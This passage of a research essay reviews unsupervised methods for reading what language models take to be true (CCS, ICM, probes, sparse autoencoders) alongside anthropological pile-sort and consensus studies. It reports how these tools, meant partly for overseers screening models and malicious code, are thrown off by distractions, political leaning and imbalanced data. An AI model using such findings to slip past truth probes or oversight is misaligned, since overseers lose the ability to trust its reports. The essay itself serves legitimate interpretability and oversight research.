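where *x*ᵢ is an example and *y*ᵢ its label. The full score is *αM* minus the number of contradictions, where *α* sets the balance between the two. A contradiction might be two labels that call different answers to the same sum correct. This penalty is needed because labelling everything "true" is also very predictable.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of statements. The first pair is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the reverse. The second is that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. To be logically consistent, the labels within each pair must be opposite. The probabilities in this table are invented.

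| Labels for the four statements | Probability of each label, given the others | *M* |
|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.9 | −0.42 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.6 | −2.04 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.3 | −4.82 |

The last labelling mixes two standards, so its labels predict one another badly. The second follows a single standard, but that standard is the reverse of what "harmless" means. ICM can score the first labelling above the second because the model has learned how people use the word. CCS doesn't use that knowledge, so it can't identify which of its two groups is true.

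Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with a few random labels, usually eight, and adds or revises one at a time. Each time, it picks the label the model rates most probable given the others, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Sometimes, mostly early in the search, it also keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it recover from poor initial labels.

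Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from people or the benchmark.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true or a misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

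They also used a variant of ICM on Claude 4 Sonnet. The untuned version of the model labelled which reply in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then trained an assistant to earn high scores from it. They trained a second assistant with a reward model based on human labels. The two assistants performed about equally well on average, though the first did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. When the researchers tested the reward models themselves, however, the one trained on human labels did better for Claude 4 Sonnet, and its advantage was largest on the hardest comparisons.

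These results are much more impressive than those of CCS, but the question was slightly different, because the researchers supplied the concept in words and the model filled in what the words cover. When Wen and colleagues decided to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun but told the model only to pick the better poem, ICM did no better than guessing. The first limitation Anthropic lists for the method is that it can't find a distinction that isn't already salient to the model.

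### How much of the gain came from coherence?

*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, January 2026) examined where ICM's gains come from. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between asking the question alone and including many correctly labelled examples. Random labels can't teach the model what is true, so they must mostly help it recognise the task. Feeding the model's own predictions back in as new examples, and removing contradictions, raised the figure to between 83% and 100%. Much of ICM's gain therefore doesn't require searching for the most coherent labels, although the feedback step probably also makes labels more predictable.

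They also found that the test on misconceptions leaked information about the correct answers. Its rule against contradictions required any two replies to a question to get the same label if they were both true or both false. For a question about the biggest European city that isn't a seat of national government, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong. If a model recognises that London is wrong, the rule gives the other three the same label. So the 90.9% is not quite an unsupervised result. The maths and helpfulness tests don't have this problem, but when Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on the helpfulness data, accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They report that other researchers had similar trouble.

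### The 2026 tests

Several of the same researchers then built datasets to resemble the cases in which overseers would need such methods. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA and prompts built from the model's own predictions. They also tested probes trained on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping the probes would work on harder material.

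The first challenge was a salient distraction. When a prompt for a maths problem mentioned a professor who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods' scores fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered most scores by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. Cluster normalisation didn't appreciably reduce the professor's effect. The researchers also tested whether the methods could identify factually correct statements from a fact-checking website. Nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. This result is more worrying than the one with Banana and Shed because it occurred without any inserted words.

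The second challenge was imbalance. An overseer looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples, which should be a particular problem for contrast pairs. If every solution in a dataset is wrong, every Yes version is false and every No version is true, so normalisation should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words. But CCS and PCA did about as well or better with only wrong maths solutions, and nobody has explained why. They did clearly worse with only correct ones. On sequences of computer commands, some of which installed malware, no method that learned from the commands exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 when 99% or more of the training examples were safe. The probe trained on easy statements about numbers reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 70B, but only 0.67 in the 8B version.

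For the third challenge in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues mixed maths problems with political questions that have no factual answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the maths and undecided about the politics. They measured how much of the spread in scores came from the maths, where 50% would mean equal confidence about both. No method that worked without labels for the task reached 60%. The prompts built from the model's own predictions classed every politically liberal answer as correct, and some of the probes had simply learned to tell maths from politics.

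The comparison with supervised methods was not quite fair, because the supervised methods received examples marked "indeterminate" or a target score of 0.5, and the other methods had no such option. This is a flaw in the test, but it is also a real difference between the methods.

Canavan and colleagues pooled 128 or 256 probes, reasoning that a less salient direction might represent truth even if the most salient one didn't. They weighted the probes either by agreement with the rest or by accuracy on the easy labelled statements. On the fact-checking data, pooled PCA directions were the only methods that tracked factual accuracy more than political leaning. The same approach failed on a set of online comments, where it found toxicity when the prompt was about sexual explicitness. Weighting by agreement also has a weakness, since most of the probes may track the same wrong feature.

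### An informant can object

Fieldworkers' informants could reject a question that did not fit their own categories. A Tzeltal speaker could answer a question frame by saying that a plant had no kinds, and Randall's informants explained which contrast mattered to them instead.

With contrast pairs, the researcher fixes the contrast between yes and no before the model processes anything, and CCS penalises a probe whose outputs don't fit it. In the table of invented outputs, the loss is 0.25 when the probe gives both versions a probability of 0.5, and 0.65 when it gives both a low probability. Burns and colleagues describe the confidence loss as a form of the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false. This rule suits a question about cats and mammals better than one about gun law. A researcher could loosen it, but would then have to decide which questions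 to exempt.

The method then returns whatever varies most between the two versions, and the researcher labels it truth. An informant might object if a fieldworker used the wrong name for a group of plants, but nothing in a probe corrects a wrong label. If nobody knows the right answers, as in the cases overseers care about most, the researcher can't catch the mistake by checking the probe's accuracy either.

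### Could any unsupervised criterion single out truth?

One response is to add conjunctions, because "and", unlike negation, does not treat true and false symmetrically. A correct labelling of "Cats are mammals and ice sinks in water" calls the first part true, the second false and the whole false. Reversing all three labels makes the first part false and the whole true, which is impossible. Burns and colleagues suggest using such conjunctions to identify which of the two groups is the true one, and this should work in principle.

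Farquhar and colleagues doubt that extra consistency rules will help much more. A model that predicts text well needs to represent what other people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as its own. If Alice is a careful thinker, her opinions will obey any law of logic or probability that researchers add. Burns has argued that there may be only a few such truth-like features, so researchers could list them and work out which is the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues reply that a model trained on the internet probably represents the outlooks of many political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people. Nobody has counted these outlooks, but the reply seems right about methods that use logic alone, because logic excludes only the inconsistent ones.

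*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of what ICM uses besides logic. It shows that several methods of this family search for the set of answers that is easiest to compress, given what the model learned from its original training text, so the supervision comes from that text. It also proves that, among methods that penalise complicated answers in this way, those whose starting assumptions are closest to the process that generated the correct answers have the best guarantee on accuracy.

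If that is right, ICM should succeed where the training text makes the truth the most coherent reading, as it mostly does for school maths. It should fail where people are consistently wrong, which Shrivastava and colleagues give as a reason not to expect such techniques to extract knowledge that people lack. ICM removes the researchers' labels but still relies on the categories of the people who wrote the training text.

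So a formal criterion applied to statements alone probably can't single out what a model itself takes to be true. Of Christiano's two reporters, even the one that predicts what a viewer would believe can be perfectly consistent. A model should use its own view differently from its picture of somebody else's, and steering could test this, as with the round objects. Moving a model along its own view of whether a bridge is safe should change the route it plans, while moving it along Alice's view should mainly change what it expects Alice to do. This test needs no truth labels, but somebody has to choose the tasks. It is also hard to pass, as Ying and colleagues found with their general truth direction.

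## Birds, fish and pile sorts

In a pile sort, informants choose the distinctions themselves by deciding which cards belong together, whereas contrast pairs build in the researcher's own distinction between yes and no. In *The Benefits of Using Cultural Domain Analysis in Applied Anthropology*, Dengah, Brewis and colleagues (2024) recommend picture cards for people who can't read. The paper also describes a project that used free lists and pile sorts to learn how American anglers thought about different fish. The project led to a campaign promoting neglected species such as amberjack, and follow-up studies found that anglers started eating more of them.

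There are three main versions.

- In a single pile sort, the informant sorts the cards once, into as many piles as seems right.
- In a constrained pile sort, the researcher fixes the number of piles. *R language libraries for free listing, pile sorting, and Q-method* (2023), a tutorial, simulates people sorting seven fruits into three piles.
- In a successive pile sort, the informant makes two piles, divides each of them in two, and goes on until every card is alone.

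### From piles to clusters

Suppose three people do a single pile sort of six birds.

| Informant | Piles |
|---|---|
| Ana | gull, duck, hawk, owl / jay, cardinal |
| Ben | gull, duck / hawk, owl / jay, cardinal |
| Cleo | hawk, owl / gull / duck / jay / cardinal |

For each pair of birds, we count how many people put them in the same pile. The counts form a co-occurrence matrix.

| | gull | duck | hawk | owl | jay | cardinal |
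|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gull | – | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| duck | 2 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| hawk | 1 | 1 | – | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| owl | 1 | 1 | 3 | – | 0 | 0 |
| jay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 2 |
| cardinal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | – |

A clustering program joins the most similar birds first. Hawk and owl join at a count of 3, then gull joins duck and jay joins cardinal at 2. The program can compare groups by averaging the counts between their members. The water birds then join the birds of prey at 1, and the songbirds join the rest at 0.

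The three people don't contribute equally to this tree. A pile of *n* cards makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so Ana's pile of four makes six. Ana made seven of the 11 matches in the matrix, Ben three and Cleo one. People like Ana are called lumpers, and people like Cleo are called splitters. If Ana had put the gull and duck with the songbirds instead of the birds of prey, the program would have joined water birds to songbirds first. A single lumper can therefore change the upper part of the tree.

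We could give each person one vote, divided equally among their pairs. Each of Ana's pairs would then count for 1/7, but Cleo's only pair would count for a whole vote. And the upper part of the tree would still depend on Ana, because nobody else put water birds with birds of prey.

Telling everyone to make three piles would even out the contributions somewhat. But Ana would have to divide birds that seemed to belong together, and Cleo would have to combine birds that didn't. The matrix wouldn't show which of those piles they would have made without the instruction.

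### A tree from every informant

A successive pile sort removes the difference between lumpers and splitters, because everyone who sorts six cards makes exactly five splits. Boster values it because it elicits the complete binary tree, including all the groupings that a language has no names for.

It also produces a tree from informants who don't have one in mind, which is why Ellen objected to methods of this kind. Six cards can form 945 different trees, and every informant's answer must be one of them. An informant who thinks of birds as ranging gradually from small to large must cut that range in two somewhere and then cut each part again, and one who finds the gull, the duck and the hawk equally different must still separate one of them first.

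*The Ethnographic Explorer* (2024), a guide to this kind of interview, warns that respondents may offer a difference simply to oblige the interviewer. It recommends then asking, "What difference does this difference make?" If the respondent can't answer, the interviewer suggests looking for a more significant difference. The question is a good check on any particular split, but the respondent still has to find a difference.

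### Birds on long tables

We can learn more by comparing informants' judgements with a classification they had no part in making. Boster, Brent Berlin and John O'Neill did this with birds in 1986. They laid specimens on tables and asked people from two neighbouring groups in the Peruvian Amazon, the Awajún and the Wambis, to name each one.

Informants often disagreed about the names, and the researchers used the disagreement as data. They scored each pair of birds for confusion, from 0 if the two had no names in common to 1 if they received the same names. Informants tended to confuse birds that scientists classify as close relatives. The confusion scores matched the scientific classification better for non-passerines, such as hawks, toucans and woodpeckers, than for passerines, or songbirds. Songbirds are the largest order of birds and the most recent to diversify, so the divisions among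 them are less clear.

The Awajún and Wambis had only named the birds. In 1987 Boster gave successive pile sorts to American undergraduates who had no training in zoology and didn't know South American birds. The students sorted 15 of the songbirds and 15 of the other birds. Boster chose the two sets to have the same structure in the scientific classification. The students' sorts agreed considerably with the judgements of the Awajún, the Wambis and the scientists, and the agreement was again stronger for the other birds than for the songbirds.

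The procedure guaranteed that every student would produce a tree, but not that it would resemble the scientific one, which is one of about 213 trillion possible trees for fifteen birds. Boster concluded that people can recognise the natural order without training, close knowledge of the birds or names for them. But using specimens probably helped, because the students could see only the birds' appearance and not how they sang, nested or fed.

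Boster later found evidence that resemblance among birds may also explain why people consider some more typical than others. Students' typicality ratings correlated more strongly with a bird's number of related species than with how common it was nearby or how often people wrote about it. If that is right, it may partly explain why Shani and colleagues found that language models, which learn from text, matched human categories much better than they matched human typicality judgments.

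### The same groups for different reasons

Roy D'Andrade asked whether the students, the Awajún and the scientists could have agreed for different reasons. Suppose three people see a gull, a jay and a cardinal, and all pick the gull as the odd one out. The first notices its webbed feet, the second its long beak, and the third the crests on the other two. They agree because these features go together.

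Medin, Ross and colleagues give a more extreme example in *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*. Wood ticks draw much the same line between mammals and other animals as people do, but they do it by detecting butyric acid. Among people, American students and Itza' Maya in Guatemala both sorted mammals into groups fairly close to the scientific ones, but the students relied heavily on size, while the Itza' used a broader range of physical and ecological features.

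Boster and D'Andrade investigated this in 1989 with a method they called reverse numerical taxonomy. In ordinary numerical taxonomy, scientists measure the features of specimens and calculate a classification from them. Boster and D'Andrade started with people's classifications and worked back to the features. They took 16 measurements of each bird's size and colour, then looked for the weight that each group of people gave to each measurement. A simple version of the calculation would be

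difference between birds *i* and *j* ≈ Σ *w*ₖ |*x*ᵢₖ − *x*ⱼₖ|

where *x*ᵢₖ is measurement *k* for bird *i* and *w*ₖ is its weight. The researcher would fit the weights to the judgements of each group of people separately and compare them.

This works only if the features don't always vary together. With just the gull, the jay and the cardinal, we could shift weight from feet to crests without changing the fit, as we could shift it from truth to approval in the invented chatbot. Adding a hooded merganser, a duck with webbed feet and a crest, would help to separate the effects of feet and crests.

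Boster and D'Andrade found that the groups all used one set of features to tell the songbirds apart and another set for the other birds, so they probably agreed for similar reasons. But all 16 measurements were of size or colour, so if one group had relied on foot shape, the analysis could have detected this only if foot shape happened to correlate with some of those measurements.

### Fish experts in Wisconsin

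Medin and colleagues looked for differences between two groups whose similar experience should have left very few. They recruited 16 Menominee, members of a Native American people in north central Wisconsin, and 16 European Americans from the surrounding area. Both groups had fished for about 40 years on average, using much the same methods to catch much the same fish.

The experts sorted cards with the names of 44 fish. The researchers asked them to group fish that "go together by nature" and to make as many groups as they liked. In the researchers' earlier studies, people told to sort by similarity had typically asked, "similar in what respects?" After the first sort, the experts could combine piles into larger ones and divide them into smaller ones for as long as they found it meaningful. Four Menominee declined to do either. Most of them had sorted by ecology, for instance by where the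 fish live, which often cuts across families of fish. A successive pile sort would have made each of them produce a full tree.

The researchers asked for the reason behind every group.

| Reason | European Americans | Menominee |
|---|---|---|
| Family or appearance ("bass family") | 62% | 33% |
| People's goals ("game fish") | 32% | 27% |
| Ecology ("river fish") | 6% | 40% |

Medin and colleagues say that the European Americans tended to sort by goals and the Menominee by ecology. The table clearly supports the claim about the Menominee, but the claim about the European Americans needs qualifying because they mostly gave family or appearance as their reason. The figures also depend on how the researchers classified the answers. All but one of the European Americans had a group of "panfish", compared with five Menominee, and the researchers counted this as a reason of family or appearance,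 although panfish are defined partly by fitting in a frying pan. Twelve European Americans and five Menominee had a group of undesirable or "garbage" fish, which is a better sign that goals mattered more to the European Americans.

The two groups' piles differed less than the reasons they gave for them. The piles correlated with scientific classification at 0.62 for the European Americans and 0.60 for the Menominee. The European Americans put trout near other prized fish, while the Menominee put them near other river fish. Size correlated with one axis on each group's map, although nobody gave it as a reason. This was probably because size is related to other distinctions people made, since bait fish are small and game fish are large. An analyst who had only the piles could easily have labelled that axis "size".

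The European Americans might simply have known less about ecology. Medin and colleagues tested this with three more tasks.

- They asked whether each of 21 fish affected each of the others, which made 420 questions in about an hour. The Menominee reported 62% of the possible relations and the European Americans 46%. The groups hardly differed on which fish eat which. Many of the relations that only the Menominee reported involved eggs or young fish.
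- They asked the experts to group fish that share a habitat, and made extra cards for fish that live in more than one. The two groups gave essentially the same answers.
- About a year after the first set of questions, they asked about 34 of the same pairs at a slower pace, roughly 30 seconds each. The European Americans' average rose from 17.3 relations to 29.3, and the Menominee average from 28.3 to 32.6. The remaining difference was not statistically significant.

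They conclude that the two groups know much the same things but organise them differently, so different facts come to mind first. The habitat task supports this well. The slower questions are weaker evidence. Each group had only 14 people, not all of whom had answered the earlier questions, and they had far fewer questions as well as more time. But the European Americans' large increase suggests that the fast questions had missed things they knew. A single pile sort can likewise miss distinctions that informants know well but don't think of first.

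### Consensus without an answer key

Medin and colleagues used cultural consensus analysis to find out whether the experts shared one way of sorting. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder introduced the method in 1986. It lets researchers infer shared knowledge from agreement among informants, even when the researchers don't know the right answers.

The simplest version uses yes-or-no questions. Each informant knows the community's answer to some proportion *D* of the questions and guesses the rest. After a correction for lucky guesses, the expected agreement between two informants is one's *D* multiplied by the other's. Suppose that Ana and Ben's corrected agreement is 0.72, Ana and Cleo's is 0.63, and Ben and Cleo's is 0.56. Then

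*D*(Ana)² = (0.72 × 0.63) / 0.56 = 0.81

so Ana knows 90% of the answers. The same calculation gives 80% for Ben and 70% for Cleo. The researcher can now estimate the community's answers by giving Ana's the most weight, without ever having seen an answer key.

Researchers analyze pile sorts by correlating each person's sort with everyone else's and checking whether a single factor explains most of the agreement. According to *Subject Variations in Sorting Data*, if one factor dominates, researchers can assume that people grouped the items by a shared mental model and can safely merge their sorts. The fish experts passed this test. The first factor explained 57% of the variance and was 7.6 times as large as the second, and everyone scored positively on it.

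The method assumes that everyone draws on the same set of answers, that informants answer independently, and that each person's *D* is the same for every question. If people have copied one another or learned the same mistake, they will look knowledgeable. Methods that search a model for consistent labels have the same weakness.

One dominant factor can also hide a second scheme. Medin and colleagues therefore subtracted the agreement predicted by the shared factor from the observed agreement. For example, two experts with scores of 0.7 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.56, so if they correlate at 0.66, the extra 0.10 needs another explanation. The Menominee had more of this extra agreement with one another than with the European Americans. Merging all 32 sorts based on the first test alone could have lost the ecological distinctions that the Menominee shared.

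### Card sorts by language models

Website designers use pile sorts, which they call card sorts, to work out where people will look for things on a site. In *Card Sorting Simulator*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2025) tested whether language models could predict the results. They used 28 studies that designers had run for their own purposes, with 1,399 participants in total and typically about 34 cards per study. The participants made and named their own categories.

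The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, all now well behind the best available. Kuric and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the results in three forms. To get groups from the human sorts, they turned the sorts into a similarity matrix, mapped it by multidimensional scaling and ran a clustering program. The table compares GPT-4o's groups with the human ones on two measures, where 1 is a perfect match.

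| What GPT-4o produced | Normalised mutual information | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| A separate sort for each imagined participant | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| A similarity matrix | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| One best set of groups | 0.68 | 0.42 |

The second measure is more informative because it corrects for chance, whereas unrelated groupings can score well above zero on the first. The match is moderate, since about 11 cards on average would have had to move to turn GPT-4o's best set of groups into the human one. Claude did slightly better than GPT-4o, scoring 0.73 on the first measure and 0.48 on the second, but the differences between models were small. All the models did worse with more cards and with more technical labels.

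The models' groups were sometimes too broad. In a study about finance, a model put many cards under "Financial operations", while people made several smaller groups based on which tasks they expected to do together. Models also sometimes kept a few cards together for narrow logical reasons when people had spread them among groups based on use. This resembles the difference between sorting fish by family and by what people do with them, though Kuric and colleagues give only a few examples.

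The results are limited evidence about the models' own categories because Kuric and colleagues were trying to predict how people would sort. They told each model to imagine it represented the participants. They also included an example that put a cat and a dog under "Animals" and a plane under "Means of transport", which may have encouraged sorting by kind. Leaving out the details about the participants and their instructions made no significant difference, but the models still had to answer on other people's behalf.

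Kuric and colleagues left the number of groups open, asking for "a reasonable number of categories (more than one)" and rejecting any answer with only one. DeepSeek sometimes put every card in one group and sometimes gave almost every card its own, and the researchers counted both as errors. They probably were, but the rule against a single group would also have excluded a model that drew no distinctions among the cards.

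Fixing the number of groups would impose more. If we told a model to sort the six birds into three groups, and it distinguished only songbirds from other birds, it would have to divide one of those groups on some other basis. We couldn't tell from the answer which boundary it had added. The researchers also partly chose the number of groups in the human data. Participants made 6.4 categories on average, but the clustering program typically found eight groups in their combined sorts. The models were therefore compared with a result that perhaps no participant had produced.

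Repeated sorts could show which groups a model makes consistently, but we couldn't treat them as answers from independent informants. In five of the 28 studies, GPT-4o gave every imagined participant the same sort. Consensus analysis would find perfect agreement there, although one model gave all the answers.

The procedure that Medin and colleagues used with the fish experts would be more informative. A researcher could ask a model to sort the fish without mentioning other people or specifying a number of groups, then give it the option of combining or dividing the groups. Next, the researcher could ask it to sort the same fish by habitat. If it did this well but never used habitat unprompted, we would know that the first sort had missed a distinction the model could draw. We would have to test separately whether it used habitat in other tasks, such as planning a fishing trip.

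## Sparse autoencoders and the features they find

In a card sort, researchers ask a model to group things, but with a sparse autoencoder they can look for groups in the model's activations without asking it anything. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train, without specifying any concepts, to describe each activation as a combination of a few features and then rebuild the activation from that description. The features form a dictionary, often with tens of thousands of entries, and researchers hope that each feature stands for a single concept.

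### Taking an activation apart

1. The researcher runs text through the model and collects activations from one layer, typically hundreds of millions of them or more.
2. An encoder gives every feature a score for each activation, using the same kind of weighted sum as a linear probe.
3. A sparsity rule sets most of the scores to zero. The features that still have a positive score are active.
4. A decoder multiplies each active feature's score by that feature's direction and adds up the results. This gives the rebuilt activation.
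5. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to bring the rebuilt activations closer to the originals.

In symbols, with *a* for the activation and *â* for its rebuilt version,

*z* = *σ*(*Wa* + *c*)

*â* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

loss = ‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ* Σ *z*

Here *W* and *c* are the encoder's weights and constants, *σ* is the sparsity rule, *z* is the list of scores after the rule is applied, each *d* is a feature's direction, and *b* is another constant. The first part of the loss is the squared error, and the second penalises large scores.

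Sparse autoencoders enforce sparsity in several ways. The ReLU design sets negative scores to zero and relies on the penalty to reduce the rest. JumpReLU sets a score to zero if it falls below a threshold learned separately for each feature. TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and needs no penalty.

Suppose each activation in a toy model is a pair of numbers, where the first measures how blue a shape is and the second how square it is. The dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The encoder uses the same directions, the constants are zero, and the rule keeps only the highest score.

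| Activation | Scores | After the rule | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2, 0, 1.6 | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 4, 3, 5 | 0, 0, 5 | (4, 3) | 0 |
| (1, 3) | 1, 3, 2.6 | 0, 3, 0 | (0, 3) | 1 |

The first shape is just blue, and the second is a blue square, which has its own feature. Representing the third shape would require the first two features together, so the autoencoder loses the blue part.

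### What the method assumes

*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) sets out the two hypotheses behind sparse autoencoders. The first is that a model represents each concept as a direction and adds the directions together. The second is that only a few concepts are active at once, which allows a model to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions. The directions must then overlap, but this does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. The first hypothesis is more doubtful than the second, which seems plausible for most text because a passage such as a recipe involves only a small part of what a model knows.

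Each sparsity rule adds its own assumptions. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out which activations can make a feature active under each design. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active for all activations on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. TopK separates concepts by angle and gives every activation the same number of active features, however complex the concept is.

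They tested this first on artificial data, where they knew the right groups. They scored features by F1, which is 1 if a feature is active for every member of a group and for nothing else. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no more than 0.5 on a cluster that a straight line couldn't separate. TopK did fairly poorly on both. A new design called SpaDE, whose features respond to activations near a stored point, scored 1 on both. Using a stored point is a little like Berlin and Kay's decision to define a colour category by its best example instead of its boundary.

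Another test used five clusters that each had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variation in a cluster only when *k* was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs mostly used more features for the more complex clusters.

The results were similar for real networks. In a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE had features that matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. In DINOv2, a vision model, SpaDE's best features matched image classes such as French horns better than the other designs' features. But SpaDE has its own assumption, that concepts lie at a distance from one another, and Hindupur and colleagues do not recommend it for everything.

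These tests show convincingly that the choice of design affects which groups a researcher finds. They are weaker evidence about which design finds the model's own groups, because they score features against parts of speech and image classes, which are the investigator's categories. A feature for a real distinction that people don't draw would have scored badly.

### Days on a ring

Models represent some concepts as smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds, rather than as single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that differed mainly in one respect, such as the day of the week, a temperature or a colour. The activations formed manifolds, with the days of the week in a ring. Moving activations along these shapes, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, changed the model's answers smoothly, so the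 model probably uses the shapes.

This problem arises even in a simple case, where the seven days of the week are points on a flat ring. Four features pointing right, up, left and down can rebuild any point on the ring with at most two active at a time, and so can the same four directions rotated by any angle. Seven features, one for each day, can rebuild the days with only one active at a time, but not the points between them. All of these dictionaries rebuild the seven days perfectly, but they suggest different concepts.

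Bhalla and colleagues trained five autoencoder designs on Llama's activations and found that the autoencoders split the shapes among many partly redundant features, each covering a stretch of a curve. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some features that tracked the decade and others that tracked the last digit, and so became active every ten years. Someone who looked at only one last-digit feature might think that the model has a concept of years ending in 7.

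Temperature also formed a continuous shape in Llama. This makes it more likely that the separate dimensions for frozen treats and hot drinks in ChatGPT-3.5's triad embedding came from the method, though the two models may represent temperature differently.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to regroup related features. They looked for features that tended to be active together or to exclude one another, after allowing for how often each was active. Exclusion is useful evidence because features such as those for Tuesday and Friday divide the same domain, like the members of a contrast set. Without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one they had not looked for, which tracked how uncertain a scientific measurement was. The researchers consider this regrouping a workaround, because some features respond to several things at once and blur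 the groups.

### When the activations allow only one answer

Burling asked how many analyses would fit the same kin terms. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, ask when only one set of concepts can fit a model's activations. One of their results, adapted from earlier work, covers concepts that are directions with at most *s* active at once. If every set of 2*s* directions is linearly independent, the activations determine the whole dictionary except for the order and scale of its features.

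In the blue square example, any two directions in the dictionary are independent, but we can build the third from the first two. The condition therefore holds for *s* = 1 and fails for *s* = 2. With two features allowed, the activation (4, 3) has two exact descriptions, either 4 of "blue" and 3 of "square" or 5 of "blue square".

The theorem also assumes unlimited data, an exact fit, and concepts that can occur in every combination of up to *s*. Ordinary language breaks the last assumption whenever one concept implies another, as "poodle" implies "dog". Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't enforce the condition on directions, so they come without the guarantee, although researchers can check whether a trained dictionary meets the condition. The theorem is more encouraging than Burling was, because it shows that a unique answer is possible in principle. But it depends on knowing something about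 how the model represents concepts before looking for them, much as Hymes's reply to Burling depended on knowing which questions people ask when they sort things.

### Is there a right dictionary size?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier hope that a large enough dictionary would list a model's true concepts. A canonical set of units would be unique, complete, and impossible to divide further. The tests used dictionaries for GPT-2 with 768 to 98,304 features.

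One test of completeness was to insert features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A new feature had added information if the rebuilt activations improved, and mostly duplicated existing features if they got worse. Small dictionaries do leave things out. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure".

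Larger dictionaries also divide the features that smaller ones found into more specific ones. This is called feature splitting, and the general category may disappear in the process. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general.

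Larger dictionaries can also combine features. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features needs a colour feature and a shape feature to describe each coloured shape, but a dictionary with nine can have a single feature for each combination. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary. In the toy example, describing (4, 3) as blue and square gives scores that add up to 7, while "blue square" alone gives a score of 5.

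To see whether real features were combinations, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts such as scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. The feature for rugby had parts for sport, Ireland and words that start with R. This method resembles componential analysis and has a similar weakness. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and they came from another sparse autoencoder, so they may not be basic units either.

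Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is uniquely correct, and suggest trying several and choosing the one that suits the task. Choosing the number of piles in a constrained pile sort is a similar problem, except that a card goes into only one pile, while dozens of features can be active for one activation.

### The word "short"

A feature can also miss some examples of the category it seems to represent. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word, using dictionaries that Google DeepMind had published for Gemma-2-2B. One feature was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", although the model could spell it. Instead, a separate feature for "short" was active. Its direction pointed only about a fifth as strongly towards "starts with S" as the main feature's did, but it was about five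 times as active, so it contributed a similar amount to that direction.

Chanin and colleagues found that removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's tendency to give S as the first letter. When they took the "starts with S" part out of the feature before removing it, the removal had no significant effect, so the "short" feature had absorbed the more general "starts with S" feature.

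The sparsity penalty explains why. If "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the word "short" contains one unit of each, two separate features would have scores adding up to 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them can rebuild the same activation with a score of √2 ≈ 1.41. The penalty therefore rewards the autoencoder for keeping the general feature inactive whenever the specific one is active. In an artificial test with four concepts, the autoencoder recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another.

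Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and changing the dictionary size or sparsity did not remove it. They could detect it only because they had a supervised probe for first letters to compare the features with. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, also measures absorption with such a probe. People know which words start with S, so they can easily list the ones a feature for S misses. They would have no such list for a feature that stood for a distinction they have no name for.

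### The same activations, different features

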